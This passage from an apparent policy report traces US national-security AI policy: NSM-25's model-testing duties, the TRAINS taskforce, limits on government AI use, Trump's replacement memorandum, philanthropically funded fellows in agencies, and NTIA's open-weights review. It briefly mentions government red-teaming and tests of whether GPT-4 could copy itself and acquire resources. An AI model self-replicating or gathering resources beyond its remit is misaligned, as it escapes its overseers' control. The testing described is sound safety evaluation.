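| 21 February 2025 | Energy: seek to develop nuclear and radiological tests | Tests of Anthropic's models began before the memorandum |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Institute: pursue tests of two frontier models before release | Very probably done |
| 22 April 2025 | Institute: issue guidance for developers | Second draft in January 2025; apparently no final version |
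| 22 April 2025 | Institute: develop or recommend benchmarks | Unclear |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute: plan classified chemical and biological tests | Unclear |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Institute and Energy: first annual reports to the president | Unclear |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy: pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Unclear |
| 17 April 2026 (540 days) | White House offices: guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | Unclear |

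The record is thin partly because classified tests and reports to the president leave few public traces. Agencies may have done much more than the table shows, and some may have stopped work after the change of president, but outsiders cannot tell. Even a complete list of finished tasks would not show whether the tests were any good.

The institute probably met its duty to test two models by testing OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, records tests by the American and British institutes before release. The tests of both models took place under the August agreements and would very likely have happened without the memorandum. The institute's published test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't count, because Anthropic released that model two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

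At least some nuclear testing also began before the memorandum. Anthropic has said that it started working with the National Nuclear Security Administration in April 2024, six months before Biden signed. The memorandum set a deadline for this work and required reporting on it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a tool to tell dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

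### The taskforce and the draft guidance

The clearest result of the memorandum was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up on 20 November 2024 to coordinate AI testing across the government. NIST linked the taskforce directly to the memorandum in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose first members were the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

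Taskforce members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-team exercises. Their work went beyond the subjects in section 3.3 to include critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The memorandum didn't explicitly call for a taskforce, but its order to share results and expertise would have been hard to carry out without one.

The taskforce continued under the new president. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. ExecutiveGov reported that the institute's successor had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST (2026) wrote that month, in announcing new agreements with companies, that developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards and that the agreements supported classified testing. Whether the unpublished 2024 agreements provided such access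 had been a major uncertainty.

The guidance for developers made less progress. NIST had published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 under Executive Order 14110. It advised developers to predict how people might misuse a planned model, protect its weights from theft, measure its dangerous abilities, and put safeguards in place before release. A second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It added detail on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons, and covered most of the topics Biden had listed. The comment period ended in March under Trump, and the institute does not appear to have issued a final version.

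### Rules for the government's own use of AI

On the day he signed the memorandum, Biden's staff published the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Its subject was the government's own conduct. It applied to AI in national security systems, which the rules for ordinary federal agencies did not cover. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

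- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion, disability or similar characteristics;
- infer a person's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
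- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics solely from biometric data, such as images of their face;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without adequately warning readers;
- take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

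These bans varied in strength. Two covered only unlawful acts, which agencies were already barred from committing. The rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports let agencies use AI if they took certain precautions. The bans on automating nuclear decisions and final immigration rulings were firmer.

Agencies could go ahead with a second group of uses, called "high-impact", if they took precautions. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. From 22 April 2025, an agency had to assess the benefits and risks of each such use in writing, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Autonomous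 weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department directive, 3000.09.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for up to a year and renew the waiver. The officer had to show in writing that a precaution would increase risks to safety or rights, seriously obstruct critical operations or gravely damage national security. Officers could not delegate this power and had to report every waiver to the head of their department and the national security adviser within three days, but the public would learn only the number of waivers.

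### The civil liberties criticism

Civil liberties groups had wanted rules for these systems for some time. In December 2023, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that exemptions for national security were undermining the government's AI rules. The framework partly addressed their concerns, but on the day it appeared, Toomey complained that it still let national security agencies police themselves.

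The text supports him. The official who could waive the precautions was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. An independent reviewer had to evaluate a high-impact system only "to the extent practicable", and could be another official at the same agency. Agencies had to send the national security adviser a list of their high-impact uses every year, whereas ordinary agencies generally had to publish theirs. A person harmed by a breach could not sue under the framework.

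Officials had reasons for some of this. A public list of how the NSA uses AI could help the people it spies on, and commanders sometimes have to act before a review is finished. CSIS thought the reporting duties would keep officers from granting too many waivers. According to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*, the White House also promised to update the framework regularly. These reasons justify keeping the details secret, but not excluding judges and other independent reviewers with security clearances. Courts already review some secret surveillance, and officials could have proposed similar review for the riskiest uses of AI.

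There was little time to find out how well the system worked. Biden's appointees were gone before the precautions became compulsory.

### Who shaped the memorandum

According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the memorandum fulfilled section 4.8 of the 2023 order, but that section had not asked for the program to test commercial models that appears in section 3.3 of the memorandum. The program was added during the following year.

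Sullivan's National Security Council staff were in charge of the draft. The institute's officials had an obvious interest in section 3.3 and could have written much of it, but the public record does not show who wrote any clause. RAND was reportedly involved in section 4 of the order, and that might have included section 4.8, but this would only show that RAND helped request a memorandum.

The National Security Commission on AI is a more plausible source for the memorandum's parts on competition. Congress created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. RAND's Jason Matheny was a member before he joined the Biden White House. In its final report of March 2021, the commission called for more foreign talent, shared computing resources and faster buying of AI. It also wanted the government to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear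 weapons. These themes all reappear in the memorandum or the framework.

However, three and a half years passed between the two documents, and by then many officials of both parties held these views. The commission probably had some diffuse influence. That influence does not explain section 3.3 well, because the commission reported 20 months before ChatGPT came out and did not propose a government program to test companies' new models before release.

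Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue the commission's work. In April 2023 it published a national security supplement to NIST's general guide to managing AI risk (SCSP 2023). The supplement had a similar purpose to the 2024 framework, but there is no sign that the framework's drafters used it. They had a closer model in the White House budget office's March 2024 rules for other agencies, which already provided for chief AI officers, minimum precautions and waivers. Biden's memorandum required the framework to be as consistent as possible with those rules.

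AI safety researchers' ideas appear most clearly in the list of dangers the institute was to test for. Any security official would have listed hacking and biological weapons. Models that automate the development of other dangerous models were a more specialized worry, which safety researchers had discussed for years. But Google DeepMind had included automated AI research in its safety policy in May 2024, and Anthropic did the same nine days before Biden signed. The drafters could have taken the idea from the companies, outside researchers or the institute's own staff, several of whom came from AI safety research.

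None of the published documents credits an outside group with any of the memorandum's clauses, and there appears to be no equivalent of Politico's report on RAND and the order. The case for outside influence on the memorandum therefore rests on shared ideas and on who worked in the government at the time, which makes it weaker than the case for RAND's influence on the reporting clause.

### Review and replacement

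Trump left the memorandum in force when he revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In the same order, he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. Three days later, he began a review of work done under the AI order, and NSM-25 fell under that review too. The White House did not publish a decision on the memorandum, which formally remained in force for another 16 months.

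It is unclear how far agencies followed the memorandum in that time. Shaw had pointed out that a president can informally tell agencies to stop carrying out a memorandum before formally changing it. He expected Trump to remove the provisions on bias and discrimination first, and thought the testing provisions might survive because they put no obligations on companies. The testing continued, though the provisions for it did not last.

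Trump rescinded the whole memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but does not list that guidance. The phrase almost certainly includes the framework, since officials wrote it to carry out NSM-25, and probably the rules that individual agencies based on it.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claimed that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged them to depend on single suppliers. The first complaint presumably refers to the memorandum's provisions on discrimination and bias. The second is hard to reconcile with the text, in which Biden asked for purchasing rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive.

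Trump's main concern was suppliers' power over the military. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Under the new memorandum, agencies must make sure no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to limited waivers.

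In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" and noted that both presidents held commanders responsible for how they used AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, emphasized that Biden had sent frontier models to a civilian agency for voluntary testing, whereas Trump was bringing testing inside the national security agencies. Horowitz is right about adoption, which both presidents wanted to speed up, but Nguyen's point matters more for section 3.3. Trump did not address his memorandum to the commerce secretary or mention the institute's successor. The testing methods he ordered are for AI that the government uses, though agencies may also run joint red-team exercises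 with willing companies.

The new memorandum is also vaguer about what agencies may not do. It forbids them to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but its published text has no list of prohibited uses like the framework's and no rule about nuclear decisions. Congress had stated in the defense authorization law for 2025 that AI should not undermine the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so some limits may reappear.

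In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association, Klare saw the memorandum and the executive order of 2 June as a turn toward caution. Both are partly right, because the administration was tightening its control over AI companies while loosening the published limits on its own agencies.

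Trump rescinded NSM-25, so it no longer has legal force. The TRAINS Taskforce was still operating a month before the rescission, and Trump's memorandum does not abolish it. The government's tests of unreleased models now depend on the renegotiated company agreements and the June executive order.

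## Safety-funded fellows and experts inside the executive branch

The argument that safety advocates shaped the National Security Memorandum depends largely on who worked in the government at the time. Several officials had come from organizations funded by Open Philanthropy, which had also launched a nonprofit that was paying the salaries of fellows in federal agencies. Critics in the press and Congress suspected that these people served the interests of their former employers' donors.

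### How outsiders joined the government

An agency could hire an expert directly, as an ordinary employee on a federal salary, or borrow one under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The act covers universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits, but not commercial companies. A borrowed expert normally serves for up to two years, which the agency can extend to four. The agency and the home employer negotiate how to split the cost, so the government may repay all, some or none of the salary.

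Fellowship programs can use the same Act, but they recruit people specifically to lend them out. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the program that drew the most criticism. According to its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon pays a fellow's salary and benefits, while the host organization supervises and directs the work.

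| Route | Who paid | Who directed the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appointment | The government | The agency | Paul Christiano, US AI Safety Institute |
| Loan from a university | Georgetown University, with repayment by the government | The White House | Ben Buchanan |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon | The host office | A data scientist at BIS |

Experts borrowed under the IPA are subject to the main conflict-of-interest statutes, as federal employees are, even if an outside organization pays their salary. One of these statutes makes it a crime to take part in a matter that would affect the expert's own finances or those of the home employer. A borrowed fellow therefore could not help decide whether Horizon received a federal contract. But the statute covers only financial interests, and not those of the employer's donors, so it would not stop a fellow from working on AI safety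 rules that Open Philanthropy wanted.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the government's central personnel office lacked the data to tell how often agencies used the IPA, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The auditors still saw advantages in the program.

### Horizon's fellows and donors

Open Philanthropy started the fellowship, advertising fully funded placements of six or 12 months in executive offices, Congress and think tanks, beginning in 2022. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, had helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that CSET had often found it easier to teach policy specialists the basics of AI than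 to risk hiring technical people with no policy experience. Open Philanthropy paid almost $3 million for the first class, and Zwetsloot then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit.

Only three of the 15 fellows in the first class went to executive agencies, according to the list Open Philanthropy published. Ten went to think tanks and two to the Senate. Of the three in agencies, only Lisa Einstein, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was an AI fellow. The other two were biosecurity fellows at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

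The program grew quickly, with more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. If fellows in later classes joined executive agencies at the same rate as those in the first, about 16 of the 80 would have worked there, though the real number may be higher. By comparison, agencies hired 150 people into AI jobs in the six months after Biden signed the 2023 order.

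By August 2024, Horizon was advertising past placements at the White House, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department in its call for the next class, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. Fellows had therefore worked in the offices or departments responsible for all three measures of 2024, but the sources don't name a fellow who worked on any of the measures. The closest case is the data scientist at BIS. According to the Washington Examiner, he researched whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology, and was then offered a chance to stay in government. The newspaper gives no dates and does not mention the reporting rule.

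Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 58 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from many donors and do not identify in their filings who funded a particular grant. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore account for anywhere from about 40 percent of the total to nearly all of it. The timing of the grants is also uncertain, because Cause IQ, which also compiles tax filings, records only $3.9 million in contributions in Horizon's accounts for 2023.

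Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He said fellows and hosts chose the work, which had included audits of AI tools for equity and a study of Russian biotechnology research. Other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Horizon is also hard to describe as a Democratic project, since Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. He was chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and is now the president's science adviser.

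This account of independence is credible on daily supervision, because a fellow who ignored the host office would soon lose its trust, but it is less complete on how fellows are selected. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 invited candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", though it also said that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without a test of belief, a fellowship limited mainly to AI and biosecurity brings in people who think those subjects matter, so a donor can influence an agency without telling fellows what to write.

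### What Politico found

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the 2022 document to wide attention on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the order. Politico found that Open Philanthropy's money funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Fellows had worked for the three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's efforts on AI legislation, and current or former fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

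Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and other present harms. She also feared that federal licenses for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, objected that much of the network was "kind of hidden". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows in Congress should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests.

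There is a reasonable case for Stretton's standard, which is stricter than the law. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave no equity, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that regulation of frontier models would cost rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

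Politico's evidence is stronger for Congress than for the executive branch. Its reporters found Horizon fellows from two Senate offices at a closed forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help draft legislation. The reporters described no comparable work by a fellow in an agency. Critics most feared licensing, which none of the three measures of 2024 contained. Raji's argument about attention fits those measures better, because the reporting rule concentrated on severe dangers. But the order behind the measures also dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy, so safety advocates had not pushed these subjects off the administration's agenda.

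Politico also described advocacy from outside government. On 19 April 2023, the day RAND's president told senators to make companies report their training runs, his colleague Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished.

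### Ben Buchanan and the documents of 2026

Buchanan's hiring is the best publicly documented case of an outside expert entering the White House. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Jason Matheny, then a White House official, used the IPA to hire Buchanan from CSET, where Buchanan directed a project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

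If the reimbursement covered the full cost, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, so it very probably helped pay for his previous job. According to the newspaper, the documents contain no instructions from a donor.

The newspaper also argued that Matheny's recruits "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic". Its example was the restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, which Buchanan helped design. Anthropic endorsed the controls in a letter to the Trump administration in 2025, more than two years after Biden first imposed them. That endorsement is poor evidence that the company caused the policy. Anthropic may have wanted the controls earlier, but the article does not show this, and many security officials wanted them for military reasons.

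Buchanan could have affected all three measures, since he later became the White House's special adviser on AI. The order and the memorandum fell within that job, and the White House had made company testing part of the July 2023 commitments. But the documents cover his hiring, and nobody has published a draft showing which clauses he wrote or changed. He told the newspaper that Biden and Trump had both used the IPA to hire AI experts. His past at CSET probably made him more receptive to worries about advanced AI, though it is equally possible that those worries led him to CSET.

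### Jason Matheny's move to RAND

Matheny, CSET's founding director, left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order, so he could not have written any of the three measures as an official. His documented contribution came from outside, through his testimony and RAND's advice on the order.

Matheny's time in government still mattered after he left because colleagues such as Buchanan stayed. Alstott, another White House colleague, joined him at RAND. Matheny also once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Zwetsloot had worked for him at CSET. These connections suggest that personal recruitment explains the group's similar views better than any grant condition does. Matheny hired people he knew and trusted, as most senior officials do, and Open Philanthropy's money had helped bring many of them together.

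### Paul Christiano at the institute

Christiano had the clearest opportunity to affect the testing agreements. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release. In April 2024 Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, four months before the institute signed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. His job was to design and conduct tests of advanced models.

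The order's reporting clause predates his appointment by almost six months, so he had no official part in it. BIS wrote its proposed rule while he worked in the same department, but there is no evidence that he advised on it. He could have contributed to the memorandum's instructions to the institute, particularly the tests for autonomous behavior and for automated development of dangerous models, but no public drafts or emails confirm this.

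His influence on the tests themselves is more likely, but it had limits. His nonprofit had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but neither of the institute's first two published evaluations covered self-replication. Either he had other priorities in government or practical constraints limited what the institute could test in a few weeks. Critics who assume that an appointee will pursue an earlier agenda in office have to explain this difference.

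Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and stepped down in April 2024 to join the institute, according to a company notice. Federal ethics rules tell officials to consider staying out of matters involving organizations they served in the previous year, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Those rules may have applied to the institute's agreement with Anthropic that August, unless an ethics official authorized him to take part. There is no public record of what he did in the negotiations or what advice he received. The institute signed a similar agreement with OpenAI at the same time, which is a reason to doubt that his past role won Anthropic special treatment.

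### Lawmakers' questions

The House Science Committee questioned the institute's choice of partners before the institute had tested any models. On 14 December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans, led by chairman Frank Lucas and ranking member Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the director of NIST about AI safety research funding, according to Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They warned of "significant disagreement" among experts over how to define and measure AI safety problems, according to a Wired report reposted by AIPressRoom.

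Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* connected the letter to RAND. NIST had told committee staff that it planned to work with two outside groups on AI safety research, and the article identified RAND as one of them. A committee spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny this. NIST said only that it had received the letter and would respond through the appropriate channels. On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models, though the request may have been unrelated to the letter.

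The signatories had a good point about scientific quality. An agency that develops standards needs methods that other researchers have checked, and a new field with few funders may produce little independent criticism. They were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024, three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a request for another $10 million to establish it, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). If NIST did work with RAND, the published description of the testing agreements does not show it, and mentions only the UK AISI as a partner.

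Senator Ted Cruz took a more hostile approach on 1 July 2024, writing to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. In his letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he asked how agencies had finished so much work under the AI order after hiring only 150 people. He suggested they might have used borrowed staff, whose assignments they did not have to report to the central personnel office.

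The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, made this inference look stronger than it was. Cruz had written that agencies would have needed to hire more staff, pause other projects, give existing employees more duties, or bring in fellows through the IPA. The release replaced the first three explanations with an ellipsis, leaving only the fellows. It also raised the possibility that the administration used the IPA to hire "Big Tech AI employees", although the Act does not cover commercial companies.

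Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, but his evidence concerned wealthy individuals. He cited reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had funded the placement of associates in the White House science office, and that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Commerce. Both men had made their fortunes in technology, but the placements they funded were not made by companies. Cruz also misidentified Christiano as head of the whole institute, which Elizabeth Kelly directed.

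His request for information was much better than his argument. He asked for the name, title, office and duties of everyone working at Commerce through the IPA and similar programs, and a copy of each written agreement, by 15 July. These records would have shown whether fellows worked on the reporting rule or the company agreements. Neither he nor Commerce appears to have published an answer.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, quotes Cruz himself as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, which supports the case for hiring technical experts. It adds that fewer than 1 percent of people who earn AI doctorates enter government. In its 2025 budget, Commerce asked for 33 more positions at NIST for AI research, standards and testing. Zwetsloot argued that government needs permanent experts partly so that corporate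 lobbyists do not overpower it, and he hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. The shortage of experts explains why agencies accepted fellows. It also gave each fellow more influence, because an office with only one person who understands a subject tends to rely on that person.

### The access that AI companies had

AI companies reached officials directly, without a fellowship program. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House, 11 weeks before the administration announced the companies' voluntary commitments. In April 2024 the Homeland Security Department appointed several chief executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to the AI advisory board that Biden's order had created.

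The companies could also refuse to let the institute test their models, which gave them leverage that no seconded expert had. Horizon fellows could draft text, but their supervisors could delete it.

People moved from industry into government as well. Cruz pointed to Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staff member who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. One Horizon fellow went directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies. Zwetsloot said that former employees are sometimes critical of the companies they leave. The government also recruited through its own programs, assigning 11 experts from technology companies, start-ups and other organizations in June 2024 to help agencies carry out the AI order, according to GovCIO Media's *Presidential Innovation Fellows Tackle Federal AI in New Cohort* (2024).

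Pirate Wires reviewed 35 former Biden staff members who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities or think tanks, and some to AI companies. Future employers can influence an official as much as past ones, and the think tanks that hired these officials may depend on the same donors as the think tanks they had come from.

### Records that could show more

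The most useful records are the written agreements that the IPA requires for each assignment, which normally cover the expert's duties and the division of costs. Anyone can request them from NIST, BIS or the Energy Department under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Washington Examiner's documents show that such a request can work. Emails and drafts are harder to obtain, because agencies can withhold internal deliberations for 25 years.

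Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can request records of the president's own staff and the National Security Council five years after a president leaves office, or from 20 January 2030 for Biden's files. Biden could restrict some categories for up to 12 years, until January 2037. These include confidential advice among the president and his advisers, which probably covers the drafts that would show who wrote section 4.2 of the order or section 3.3 of the memorandum. Classified files could stay closed longer.

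A congressional committee does not have to wait to request presidential records within its jurisdiction if it needs them for its work and cannot get the information elsewhere. Cruz has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee since January 2025, so he also has a much better chance of obtaining subpoenas than he did when he wrote his letters.

Some evidence may disappear before the White House files open. Agencies generally destroy senior officials' financial disclosure reports after six years, so reports from 2021 reach that limit in 2027. The reports would list many officials' previous employers, outside income and investments, but not who drafted a clause.

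## Advice that was rejected or left unfinished

When Biden left office, the government had no limits on publishing model weights, no identity checks on foreigners who rent American computers to train AI, and no power to stop an unsafe release. BIS had not finished its reporting rule either. Safety advocates did not control the administration's AI policy, or officials would have granted most of their larger requests. Advocates may still have had influence elsewhere, but the reasons for the refusals show what limited it.

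### Publishing model weights

Once a developer such as Meta publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers, train it further and pass on copies. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see them do it or take the weights back.

In section 4.6 of his executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden saw both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" in making the weights of powerful AI models widely available. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, took comments until 27 March 2024 and counted 332.

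MIRI (2024) asked for one of the strictest rules, that developers should publish weights only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm. Published weights cannot be recalled, and nobody could reliably measure what a model could do, because new prompting methods and further training often reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. MIRI conceded that current models probably did not pose catastrophic risks and that openness helped outside researchers study them, but it wanted to set a precedent for more powerful models.

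In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also wanted better methods of forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive.

OpenAI (2024), which kept its best models closed, had a commercial interest in restrictions on its open rivals but did not ask for them. It did say that keeping models closed had helped it and Microsoft cut off state-backed hackers, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. It proposed that developers assess models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they published the weights. It also said there was not yet enough evidence to know how likely such risks were.

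Meta (2024) argued that restricting open models would give away America's lead, because other countries would supply them. It compared the restrictions to the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which the government later relaxed. Center for Data Innovation (2024) made a similar comparison. The analogy is imperfect, since a small team anywhere could write encryption software but few companies could afford to train a leading model in 2024. It still has some force, because a few of those companies were foreign. Meta also accepted that not every model should be open, and had withheld the weights of Audiobox, which people could use to impersonate voices.

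Opposition to restrictions was broad. *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, by the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, summarized 31 comments, most of which stressed the benefits of openness. The comments came from groups that seldom agree, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The list is not a fair sample, because it leaves out MIRI, the Center for AI Policy and OpenAI.

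The table sets some of the requests beside NTIA's advice.

| Who asked | Request in March 2024 | NTIA's advice in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Publish weights only when confident that they are safe | No restriction now, with the option kept open |
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights of high-risk models from wide release | No restriction now, with the option kept open |
| Center for AI Policy | Monitor and forecast AI capabilities better | Largely accepted |
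| OpenAI | Developers should assess the costliest models before release, open or closed | Government should set criteria for which models need testing before their weights come out |
| Meta | Common standards for tests and risk assessments | Accepted |
| Center for Data Innovation | No restrictions | Accepted for the present only |

### Why NTIA advised monitoring

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, NTIA weighed three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

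The result depended heavily on how NTIA measured risk. Stanford HAI (2024) had recommended judging open models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as search engines. NTIA adopted this test and added a comparison with open models that were already public. It then concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. This implied that publishing the weights of a similar model would add little danger of this kind.

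MIRI and NTIA agreed on most of the facts, including that testing methods were immature and that a release was irreversible, but they disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to show that a release was safe, whereas NTIA wanted significant evidence of danger before the government restricted one. Because evidence was scarce, releases would be blocked under MIRI's standard and allowed under NTIA's.

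Because evidence of danger might appear only after a model's weights were public, NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. Officials would test the leading closed models, track how long open models took to match them, and act during that interval, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". MIRI estimated the interval at about two years, because Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, seemed to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from March 2022. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the interval.

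The gap could be much shorter than that. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it reported was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 less than seven weeks earlier. American restrictions would not have bound DeepSeek, and NTIA had warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict weights too. The agency had also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

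The best explanation for NTIA's decision is a lack of evidence, since MIRI and OpenAI each conceded that the evidence was incomplete or that current models were probably safe. Organized opposition probably made the decision easier. Legal authority mattered less, because NTIA did not examine it in detail. The only statute it named as a possible basis for restrictions was the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress had repealed in 2018.

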